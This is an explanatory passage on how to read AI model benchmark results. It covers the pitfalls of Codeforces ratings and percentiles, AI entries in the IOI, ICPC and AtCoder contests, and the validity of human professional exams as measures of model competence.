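Zheng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek first published a rating of 2029 for its model R1 and later gave 1530 for the same version. They present this as a sign of how sensitive ratings are to the test settings. A change of contests alone could explain the drop, since Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking averaged 516 points more in combined rounds than in Division 3, with the same programs and the same formula. Comparing R1's old rating with another model's new one could easily rank the two models wrongly.

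### Which users a percentile counts

Developers often convert a rating to a percentile of Codeforces users. These are some of the pairs in Nvidia's results:

| Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|
| 1340 | 70.2 |
| 1437 | 81.3 |
| 1642 | 91.2 |
| 1789 | 95.7 |
| 1932 | 97.2 |
| 2169 | 99.1 |

A model at the 99th percentile can still be far below the best human contestants. Going from 1340 to 1437 takes a contestant past 11% of users, while going from 1932 to 2169, more than twice as many points, takes them past only 2%. The remaining 0.9% of users are rated above 2169, the best of them by over a thousand points. By the Elo formula, someone rated 2169 would finish ahead of tourist, at his 2015 rating, about once in 2,200 contests.

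Different lists of users also give different percentiles for the same rating. Together AI placed its model DeepCoder, rated 1936, at the 95.3rd percentile, while Nvidia placed Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking, rated slightly lower at 1932, at the 97.2nd. The share of users above the model is 4.7% in one list and 2.8% in the other, a larger relative difference than between the percentiles.

Counting inactive accounts could produce such a gap. Suppose a site has 100,000 active users, and 4,700 of them have ratings above 1936, so a contestant rated 1936 is at the 95.3rd percentile. If the list also includes 68,000 accounts whose owners entered a few contests, did badly and never came back, the same 4,700 people make up 2.8% of it, and the contestant is at the 97.2nd percentile with the same rating. Lists from different years can differ for other reasons too, such as growth in the number of beginners.

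Neither the list of active users nor the list of all accounts represents programmers in general. Codeforces users have chosen to practise contest problems, which many professional programmers have never tried. A percentile among active users is easier to interpret than one among all accounts, because it compares the model with people who still compete.

A model's place within one contest is a poor substitute for its rating. Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking came first of 21,249 in a Division 3 contest and 135th of 956, or about the 86th percentile, in a Division 1 contest. But the Division 1 result earned it a rating of 2673, almost a thousand points more than the Division 3 win.

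A model's percentile also depends on whether its ratings are averaged before or after they are converted to percentiles. If a model gets 1340 in one contest and 2169 in another, its average rating is about 1755, near the 95th percentile in Nvidia's list, but the average of the two percentiles is about 85. inclusionAI's script reports the percentile of the average rating, which makes a model with inconsistent results look better than the average of its percentiles would.

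### What to publish with a rating

Anyone who publishes a Codeforces rating should state the following:

- The contests, with their dates and divisions, and any that the evaluator left out. inclusionAI's script, for example, skips contests with 200 or fewer usable human results. The dates also let readers check whether the model could have memorised the solutions.
- The number of attempts per problem, the reasoning limit and tools, and whether the model learns the result of one attempt before making the next.
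- The charge for wrong attempts, the order of submissions, and whether the score includes time.
- Whether the programs ran on Codeforces' own tests or on substitutes.
- The rating equation, including whether it adds 1, and the ratings given for first place, last place and a contest with nothing solved.
- The result of each contest, the number of complete runs, and a confidence interval for the average.
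- For a percentile, which accounts the list includes and when the evaluator collected it.

For Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking, a short version might read: "1932 ± 97, averaged over 51 contests in all divisions, January to July 2025; eight independent attempts per problem, up to 128,000 tokens each; penalties for wrong attempts but not for time; ratings apparently capped in Divisions 3 and 4." A token is a word or part of a word. Another developer could then run a model on the same contests under the same rules and compare the two models contest by contest.

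## Reading results from live and recent programming contests

Since 2024, developers have tested their systems during live contests as well as on past ones. The systems get the same problems as the human contestants, at about the same time. Nobody has published the solutions yet, so the systems can't have memorised them. The organisers' tests determine whether a program is correct, and the human results show how hard the problems were.

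Even in a live contest, the developer decides much about how the system prepares and competes. The system can work on every problem at once, write thousands of programs and submit only the most promising. The developer may also have trained it for that contest.

| Date | Contest | System | Result | Place among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | OpenAI, o1-ioi | 213 of 600 points | 49th percentile |
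| July 2025 | AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI | 9% fewer points than the winner | Second, behind one of 12 finalists |
| 2025 | IOI | OpenAI, several models | Gold-medal level | Sixth, against 330 people |
| September 2025 | International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) | OpenAI, several models | 12 of 12 problems | Ahead of all 139 teams |
| September 2025 | ICPC | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | Second |
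| July 2026 | AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI | First place | Ahead of all 12 finalists |
| July 2026 | AtCoder algorithm final | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems | Ahead of all 12 finalists |
| August 2026 | IOI | Nvidia, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 535.4 of 600 points | Ahead of nearly 400 people |

Contests have few problems, so even a perfect result is limited evidence of reliability. A system with a 78% chance of solving each ICPC problem would solve all 12 about one time in twenty. A system with a 55% chance of solving each of AtCoder's five problems would get a perfect result about as often.

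### OpenAI at IOI 2024

IOI contestants get ten hours over two days for six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask. If one program earns 20 points for handling short inputs and another earns 30 for inputs with a special shape, the contestant gets 50 points. This rule favours a system that can write many different programs.

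*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes OpenAI's first entry, o1-ioi, a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. For each subtask, it wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups.

| Submissions allowed per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
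|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 |
| 50 | By rank | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The 362 points o1-ioi scored with 10,000 submissions are not a gold-medal performance, because no contestant may submit that many programs. The score does show that o1-ioi had written programs worth 149 more points than it earned under the contest's submission limit, but couldn't identify them.

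On simulated Codeforces contests, the same system got a rating of 2214, which OpenAI put at the 98th percentile. This is higher than its 49th percentile at the IOI at least partly because IOI contestants are the best school-age programmers their countries can send, while Codeforces is open to anyone. Selecting which programs to submit also raised the rating substantially, from 1807 with no selection to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public sample tests, and to 2214 with the full selection procedure.

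OpenAI later gave the 2024 IOI problems to its next model, o3, which scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning. The contest took place after o3's training cutoff, and a search of the training data found none of the problems, so contamination is unlikely. But the test was retrospective, and a developer who already has the problems and the scoring can try several methods and report the best, which a live entrant can't do. An earlier version of o3 got a simulated Codeforces rating of 2724.

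### Gold medals in 2025

The IOI gives medals to about half of its contestants and gold to about a twelfth, so OpenAI's sixth place in 2025 was well within the gold range. The system competed in an online track with the usual time and submission limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). OpenAI used several general-purpose models together and trained none of them specifically for the olympiad.

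At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test. Ties go to the team with the lower total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission to a problem the team eventually solves. The best human team in 2025 solved 11 of the 12 problems.

OpenAI's first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the twelfth. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), explained that an experimental model chose which programs to submit and also solved the twelfth problem. Many reports credit GPT-5 with the other 11, but GPT-5 by itself might have submitted more wrong programs.

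Google's system ran several copies of Gemini on each problem, and the copies ran tests and built on one another's attempts. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the system solved ten problems in 677 minutes, which would have placed it second. On the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), the second-place human team solved ten in 1,116 minutes. Google made 17 submissions for its ten problems, so even if the 677 minutes leave out penalties, the seven wrong submissions would add only 140 minutes and Google would still place second.

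The organisers confirmed that Google's programs were correct but did not check the system that produced them. Google competed in a remote online environment under ICPC rules, while a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings quotes a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". OpenAI's 12 to 10 lead therefore does not come from a like-for-like comparison of the two systems.

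### Separating the model from the system

Nvidia's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful breakdown of where such scores come from. The researchers started with a small model and measured its score on the IOI 2025 problems after each change.

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 |
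| After training on solutions from a stronger model | 280 |
| After further training that rewarded correct programs | 291 |
| With 10 selected submissions per problem | 361 |
| With 50 submissions in five rounds | 468 |

The results in the last two rows come from a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. Software removes those that don't compile, picks ten that differ from one another, and submits them. The model then receives some of the earlier programs with their subtask scores and tries to earn the remaining points.

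Training added 161 points and GenCorrect another 177. Extra attempts could not have replaced the training. If the original model could submit 200 programs per problem and keep the best score on each subtask, it would get 272 points, less than the trained model gets with one submission. The trained model would get 461 points with 200 submissions. GenCorrect reached about the same score with 50 because the model used the feedback.

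The number of rounds can also change which model scores higher. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC trailed the smaller model 344 to 361 after the first round but led 502 to 468 after the fifth.

A gold medal can therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports what it calls a solid gold medal on the IOI 2025 problems for another small model, which scored 439.28, about one point above the threshold of 438.3. The same model scored about 223 with one program per problem in the tests by Ficek and colleagues. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b also reached gold, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026), with a system that generates and sorts many programs. It scored about 244 with one program per problem.

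Medal claims based on old ICPC problems need even more care. Nvidia's small model solved an average of 9.4 of the 2025 problems after several rounds. Ficek and colleagues note that the fourth-placed team won gold with nine, but every team from fourth to thirteenth place solved nine, and time penalties decided whether they won gold, silver, bronze or nothing.

### AtCoder's finals of July 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 people to each of its two annual finals. In the algorithm final, a program must give exact answers, as on Codeforces. In the heuristic final, contestants get one problem with no known best answer, and better solutions earn more points.

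OpenAI sponsored the 2026 event and entered both finals. The contest page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, announced the match in advance and offered a 600,000 yen bonus to a human winner who beat the system. Because the match was announced, a loss by OpenAI would have been public, as its 2025 loss was. If a developer instead runs a system privately during a contest, outsiders may never hear about a bad result.

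The algorithm final had five problems worth 8,300 points in total, and contestants had seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five, and the human runner-up scored 4,300. The 4,000-point gap comes from two problems, C and E, which no person solved. The system solved the first three problems easily but needed about three hours for D, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software for using more computing power, and that it had no internet access. OpenAI did not say how much computing power the system used, so its cost can't be compared with that of other systems.

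In the heuristic final, contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions. The organisers scored each final program on new inputs, so a program tuned to the inputs used during the contest would lose its advantage. They had also chosen a problem meant to suit people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but OpenAI still won. Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho), who had beaten OpenAI's model the year before, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

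A single heuristic contest is weak evidence because it has only one problem, but an AI had also won an earlier one. An agent from Sakana AI, built on several companies' models, came first against 804 people in a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest.

### Nvidia at IOI 2026

Nvidia ran the large Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC during the IOI in August 2026, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, and a gold-medal cutoff of 361.12. The system had no internet access and kept to the limits on time and submissions. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the IOI supervised it.

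Nvidia had tuned the system on the IOI 2025 problems. It retrained the model on solutions from a better teacher and let it write 1,000 programs per problem in the last round instead of 200. It also stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which cut its one-program score on the 2025 problems from about 356 to 317 but made it 3.7 times as fast. Nvidia judged that a weaker model with more attempts would do better within the time limit.

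After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard procedure five times on the 2026 problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below Xu, and another live run might have too. The live score of 535.4 is well within this range, so it is weak evidence that the special preparations helped.

Xu's score involved luck as well, since it was the best of nearly 400 and the highest score in a large group usually includes some. However, Xu said in an interview that the first day had gone badly (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). For a single contest, the comparison with the winner is probably fair to both sides, but their resources were unequal, since Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors.

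### Larger sets of recent problems

Collections of recent problems lack the safeguards of a live contest but contain many more problems, so they are better for showing which kinds of problem a model fails. For LiveCodeBench Pro, released in 2025, olympiad medallists sorted the problems by type. Without tools, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. Models did well where a known technique and careful coding were enough, and badly where the solution depended on an unusual observation or on many special cases. Compared with people's failed submissions, the model's more often had a mistake in the idea and less often had one in the code.

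The strongest systems no longer have that weakness. AtCoder's algorithm finals are known for problems that take a lot of thought and little code, and OpenAI solved all five in 2026. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have also risen. In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with one program per problem, and 74.5% for Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC. They don't split these scores by difficulty, so the scores can't be compared with the 53% and 0%.

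*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 ranked at about the 82nd percentile of contestants and gpt-oss-120b at the 60th. An IOI gold medal starts at about the 92nd percentile, so gpt-oss-120b did much worse here than its gold medal suggests. The contests differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra attempts and sorting used to win the medal. Stronger models tended to spend more of their reasoning on analysing the problem precisely and less on switching between approaches.

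The reliability of a collection also depends on the quality of its tests. If the tests contain only small inputs, for example, a program that is far too slow will pass. *AetherCode* (2025) argues that weak tests have made models look closer to the best human programmers than they are. LiveOIBench avoids much of this problem by using the olympiads' official tests, an average of 60 per problem.

Weak tests inflate scores more when a model gets many attempts. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing. The model gets undeserved credit 5% of the time with one attempt and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of the time with 50 independent attempts. An evaluator can look for weak tests by running programs known to be wrong and checking whether any pass, as Nvidia did with its training problems.

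### Measuring systems that beat every contestant

Once a system beats every contestant, its percentile can't rise further. A system that narrowly wins and one that solves everything in ten minutes get the same rank. A performance rating doesn't separate these two systems either, because the rating for first place depends on the formula and the number of entrants.

Contest scores can show improvement until a system earns every point. Nvidia's system missed 65 of the 600 points at IOI 2026, so a better one could still outscore it there, but OpenAI's earned every point in AtCoder's algorithm final. Heuristic contests have no such limit, but their points are hard to interpret. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Psyho's winning score in 2025 was 9.5% higher than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that he was 9.5% better. An estimate of how long people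 would need to match a score is easier to understand. Psyho guessed a few days in 2026, and organisers could test such an estimate by letting some finalists continue past the time limit.

Solving times can distinguish systems that solve the same problems. On earlier AtCoder contests, OpenAI's system typically finished all the problems in under an hour, so the three hours it needed for problem D show that D was much harder for it. Times for different companies' systems are less comparable because they depend on hardware.

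Submissions are easy to count, but most of a system's attempts may never be submitted. At IOI 2026, Nvidia's system could write 1,800 programs per problem and submit at most 50 of them.

Cost would be the fairest basis for many comparisons, but developers rarely publish enough to calculate it. Nvidia used at most 760 processors at once over ten hours, so the total was at most 7,600 processor-hours. For a rough minimum, suppose Nvidia's system wrote all 10,800 programs it could write for the six problems, using about 84,000 tokens for each, as on the 2025 problems. That would be about 900 million tokens, or about 340 processor-hours at the speed Nvidia measured. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, so the cost of the result remains uncertain even though the paper is unusually detailed.

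Harder problems give scores room to improve again, but if no person can solve them in the time allowed, human results can't be used to judge their difficulty. Organisers could give people days instead of hours, or compare AI systems directly on the same problems with the same budget, so that a developer can't gain a lead just by running more attempts.

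## Testing whether a score means the same for a model as for a person

Examiners can treat a candidate's high score as evidence of wider competence because people usually develop the tested and untested skills of a job together. Models learn mostly from text, so they may have the tested knowledge without the other skills. A model's score alone can't show whether it has both, because the evidence linking exam scores to wider competence comes from people.

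### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. One or two well-chosen questions can reveal the misunderstanding. The researchers define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept.

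A keystone is a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings are ones that people also have. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognized that the word didn't rhyme. We would not expect this from a person who could explain the scheme correctly. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

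"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified about 28% of examples and got 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. The paper argues that people would do better, but it bases this on selected examples and did not test people. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also fail to spot it in a Reddit post. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

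### The Spanish health exams of January 2026

A more direct test is to compare which questions are hard for people and for models. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) does this with Spain's exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Spain admitted 34,553 candidates to the 2026 competition for 12,366 places. Each exam has about 200 four-option questions, and a wrong answer loses a third of the points a right one earns.

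The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, along with Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They ran each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt, making 12 configurations. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 of the 839 valid questions correctly (94.8%). In medicine it got 202 of 203 right (99.5%), while the average candidate got 65%.

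The researchers measured difficulty by item facility, the share of test-takers who answer a question correctly. They calculated it separately for people and for the 12 configurations, on the 828 questions with complete data. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.45. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups, and 0 would mean no relation.

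A correlation can be well below 1 even if people and models find questions hard for the same reasons. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so their scores don't show which of those questions were harder for them. The researchers therefore simulated a panel of models that shared one difficulty scale with people and had the same advantage on every question. An advantage that raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to 95% multiplies the odds by 19, so it raises a 20% chance to 83%.

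The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, and none of its 2,000 runs gave a value as low as 0.40. It also predicted about 51 questions that all 12 configurations but fewer than half of the people would get right, whereas there were actually 147. No question was easy for people and hard for the models, but the simulation predicted that too, so the lack of such questions isn't evidence of a difference.

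The models' advantage therefore seems to vary from question to question, perhaps because some questions depend on obscure facts that models remember well. But the gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may overstate how much it varies. The 12 configurations come from only four models, and versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so a simulation that treats them as 12 independent test-takers will predict too close a match with human difficulty. The models also couldn't see the images for 24 of the 828 questions, which made those questions harder for a reason that didn't affect people. The psychology exam had no image questions, and its correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for the other three.

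The study also covers only one year's exams. Each configuration took them once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Only 160 questions had any wrong answers from the models, so the comparison of difficulty depends heavily on those. The researchers didn't test for contamination.

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also found weak correlations when it compared 21 models with students, with 0.13 for US medical licensing questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. But they also solved 76% of all the medical questions, and the study does not simulate how low a correlation these ties alone would produce.

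### Wrong answers and missing images

When the models in the Spanish study answered wrongly, they usually chose the distractor most popular with candidates. They did so in 63.7% of 672 wrong answers, whereas choosing at random among three distractors would give 33%. People who miss a question don't choose at random either. If 40% of candidates choose B and 10% each choose C and D, two thirds of those who are wrong choose B. García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated that models choosing distractors in the same proportions as people would pick the most popular one 64.9% of the time. The difference of about one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

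This result is no evidence that models make different mistakes from people. It also doesn't show that they share people's misconceptions, because two test-takers can choose the same plausible wrong answer for different reasons.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) found a similar pattern on 3,202 questions with real student answers. A very small model chose the students' most common wrong answer in about 52% of its errors, and larger models did so in up to 59%. The researchers called this tendency striking. Comparing it with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong answers overstates how striking it is, because students who answered wrongly would also have chosen the most common wrong answer more than a third of the time.

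The Spanish study also looked at questions on which the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. People got 24% of these right and the models 80%, compared with 96% for the models on the other questions. So the models did worse where people often went wrong, but still avoided most of the traps. (There are 147 of these trap questions too, but only 77 of them are among the 147 that were hard for people and perfect for models.)

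In medicine, where the models could see the images, they correctly answered 89.9% of image questions and 96.6% of the others. In nursing and pharmacy, where they couldn't see the images, they correctly answered 71.2% of image questions and 95.1% of the others. Because the exams differ, we can't use these figures to measure how well the models interpret images. But 71.2% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the image questions must be answerable from the text alone. A correct answer to one of those questions is poor evidence that a model can interpret the image.

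### Comparing people and models question by question

Two groups can have equal total scores but different abilities. Suppose 100 trainee doctors and 100 separately trained models take a five-question exam, and every doctor and model gets exactly three questions right.

| Question | Trainees correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name the antidote to a common poison | 90 | 90 |
| Calculate a drip rate | 80 | 50 |
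| Notice that two of a patient's drugs interact | 70 | 35 |
| Recall a rare side effect | 40 | 80 |
| Recall the gene behind a rare disease | 20 | 45 |

Both groups average 60%, but a typical trainee earns the marks by calculating and noticing, while a typical model earns them by recalling. A hospital that knew only the total scores would greatly overestimate how well the models calculate drip rates.

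Testing specialists call this differential item functioning. It occurs when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a common way to test for it, which is to fit an equation like this one to each question:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b*θ + *cG*.

*P* is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, usually estimated from the whole exam, and *G* is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If *c* is zero, a person and a model of equal ability are equally likely to answer the question correctly. In the example everyone has the same total, so *c* can be calculated directly from the table. For the drip rate, the odds of a correct answer are 4 for trainees and 1 for models, so *c* = ln(1/4) ≈ −1.4. For the rare side effect, *c* = ln 6 ≈ 1.8. Adding a term, *d*θ*G*,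 lets the gap between the groups change with ability.

The groups being compared must differ in something other than ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* divided students into a stronger and a weaker half by their estimated ability, then tested whether the two halves performed differently at equal ability. For one question, this gave a *c* of 76.61, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 10³³. That figure comes from a fault in the method, so it isn't evidence that the question is biased.

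People and models must also overlap in ability, which is hard to arrange when leading models outscore nearly every candidate. An evaluator can use weaker models or compare strong ones with the best candidates. Telling a strong model to answer like a weak student doesn't work, because accuracy typically changed by less than 1% when Li and colleagues tried it. An evaluator also can't count 100 runs of one model as 100 test-takers, because the runs differ only by chance.

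The test also needs each candidate's answers, but exam boards often publish only totals. García-Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't run it because they had no individual answers. An evaluator without individual answers can still compare item facility and distractor choices, as they did, using a simulation to allow for ties and a baseline that reflects how people choose distractors.

Even if the test finds no problem questions, that doesn't prove a score means the same for both groups. Because θ comes from the same exam, the test can only find questions that are unusually easy or hard for models relative to the other questions. If every question overstated the models' wider competence by the same amount, *c* would be zero throughout, and only evidence from outside the exam could reveal the error.

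### Objections to using human tests

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that professional exams are the wrong way to compare models with people. A model has seen so many similar questions that it can pass with shallower reasoning than a person needs. The exams also test subject knowledge, which is what models are best at, more than practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer studies of professionals using AI in their actual work, using both close observation and measurements.

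Their point about shallow reasoning was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI's system has since solved new AtCoder problems that no finalist could solve, which is hard to explain by similarity to old examples. Their point about practical skill still holds, because a bar exam leaves out the same skills however good the model is.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for it. It compares current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. It calls for evidence of measurement invariance before researchers interpret a model's score as a human trait. Measurement invariance means that people and models with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer. Differential item functioning is a failure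 of invariance in a single question.

Their worked example is a personality test. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the test-taker is inventive. That trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers but only 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The example shows why invariance needs testing before anyone assumes it, but it is weak evidence that exams would fail such a test. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions 100 times, so they measured random variation in one model instead of differences between models, and its answers to 18 of the 60 items never varied. Personality items also have no correct answers.

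Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Their objection is to treating the scores as measures of human-like traits.

### What would count as evidence of an ability

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. The table shows how each account applies to a model's bar exam score.

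| Account | When the score measures legal reasoning | Evidence it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Legal reasoning exists in the model, and differences in it cause differences in scores | A mechanism inside the model that produces legal reasoning and affects the score |
| Inferential | Evidence supports every step from the score to its intended use | Sound grading, stable results on new papers, and good results in the intended use |
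| Nomological | The score is related to other scores as the theory predicts | Strong correlations with related abilities and weak ones with unrelated abilities |

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. Researchers have so far found mechanisms inside models mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition, so the causal account requires evidence that nobody can yet supply for reasoning. The inferential account gives little help in defining reasoning, while a nomological network does define it. In one theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning includes continuing number sequences and solving logic puzzles. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but not necessarily high emotional intelligence.

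If models' scores don't fit the network, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, but accepts that a theory of human abilities may need changes for models. A good fit can also be misleading. Factor analyses across benchmarks have found that most scores rise together in a mix of small and large models, so a strong correlation between reasoning and memory is weak evidence for the theory. Finding weak correlations where the theory predicts them would be better evidence, because general improvement would make those correlations strong.

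I think the inferential account is the most practical for someone deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, because it starts from that use. García-Hidalgo and colleagues applied a version of it to the Spanish exams and concluded that their results supported the grading of the answers but left clinical competence untested.

### Whether a score can be useful anyway

A law firm may not care whether a model reasons like a lawyer, as long as its exam score predicts its usefulness. Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that stronger claims need more evidence. Using a model to classify text may require only evidence that it is accurate and reliable, but claiming that it has a psychological trait requires much more evidence. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) avoids the stronger claim by treating its scores as a measure of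 performance, not of underlying competence.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps of human reasoning is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. If so, a difference in method between a model and a person isn't a reason to dismiss the model's score. But the argument doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the exam.

Even Mancoridis and colleagues agree that a score predicts results on similar questions. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. They doubt only that the score predicts results on other tasks, which are usually the ones that matter.

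A model with an unusual pattern of strengths can still be useful, but users may misjudge when to trust it. Someone who sees it answer very hard questions will probably assume that it can answer easy ones. That assumption held on the Spanish exams, where all 12 configurations correctly answered the tenth of the questions that people found easiest. The potemkin examples suggest that the assumption is less safe when the task changes from answering a question to applying the answer.

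To show that exam scores predict how well models do useful work, researchers would have to compare the two across many models. They would then have to test the relationship on models they hadn't used to find it, and repeat the test as training methods change. If developers start training heavily on practice exams, scores can rise without any improvement in the work, and predictions based on older models will then be too high for the new ones.

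## Checking exam scores against professional work

An exam score has predictive validity if it predicts results outside the exam, such as how well someone does a job. To measure this for AI models, researchers would give the same models an exam and real work tasks. People who don't know the exam scores would grade the work, and researchers would then calculate how strongly the grades correlate with the exam scores. The models would need the same settings for both, because the effect of a change in settings can be mistaken for a difference between the exam and the job.

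*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 43 tests of AI agents with 1,016 occupations and notes that it is still unclear how scores on existing tests translate into real jobs. Most of the evidence comes from studies that look only at work, so readers have to compare the results with exam scores from elsewhere.

### Why scores near the top predict little

Suppose exam scores and work results correlate at 0.8 across all models, and the exam scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Among the leading models, the standard deviation may be only 2 points. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the leading models' standard deviation divided by that of all models, the correlation among the leading models is

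*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.1, this gives 0.08/√0.3664 ≈ 0.13. The relation between exam and work is the same as before, but the leading models' exam scores are too similar to reveal it. Statisticians call this range restriction. (The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter at all levels.)

Random error in exam scores also makes their relation to professional work harder to see. The six models that OpenAI compares on GPQA Diamond differ by at most 3.4 points, and a single score on its 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

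Range restriction affects people too. A law firm sees work only from lawyers who passed the bar exam, and a hospital only from licensed doctors. Even if exam scores hardly correlate with performance among these people, the exam may still be good at keeping out candidates who would do the job badly. Nobody can check this directly, because those candidates never get to practise.

Adding older and weaker models widens the range, but because newer models are better at almost everything, even a history exam would then probably predict how well models write software. Researchers should therefore check whether the exam predicts work better than a model's release date does.

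These comparisons also need many models. If ten models give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 models, the interval for the same correlation runs from 0.31 to 0.79. Models from the same developer are so alike that they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

### Medical chatbots and their users

The most careful comparison of exam questions with practical use comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written cases, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had revised the cases until they agreed on the right action, and four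 others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search. They also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
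| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

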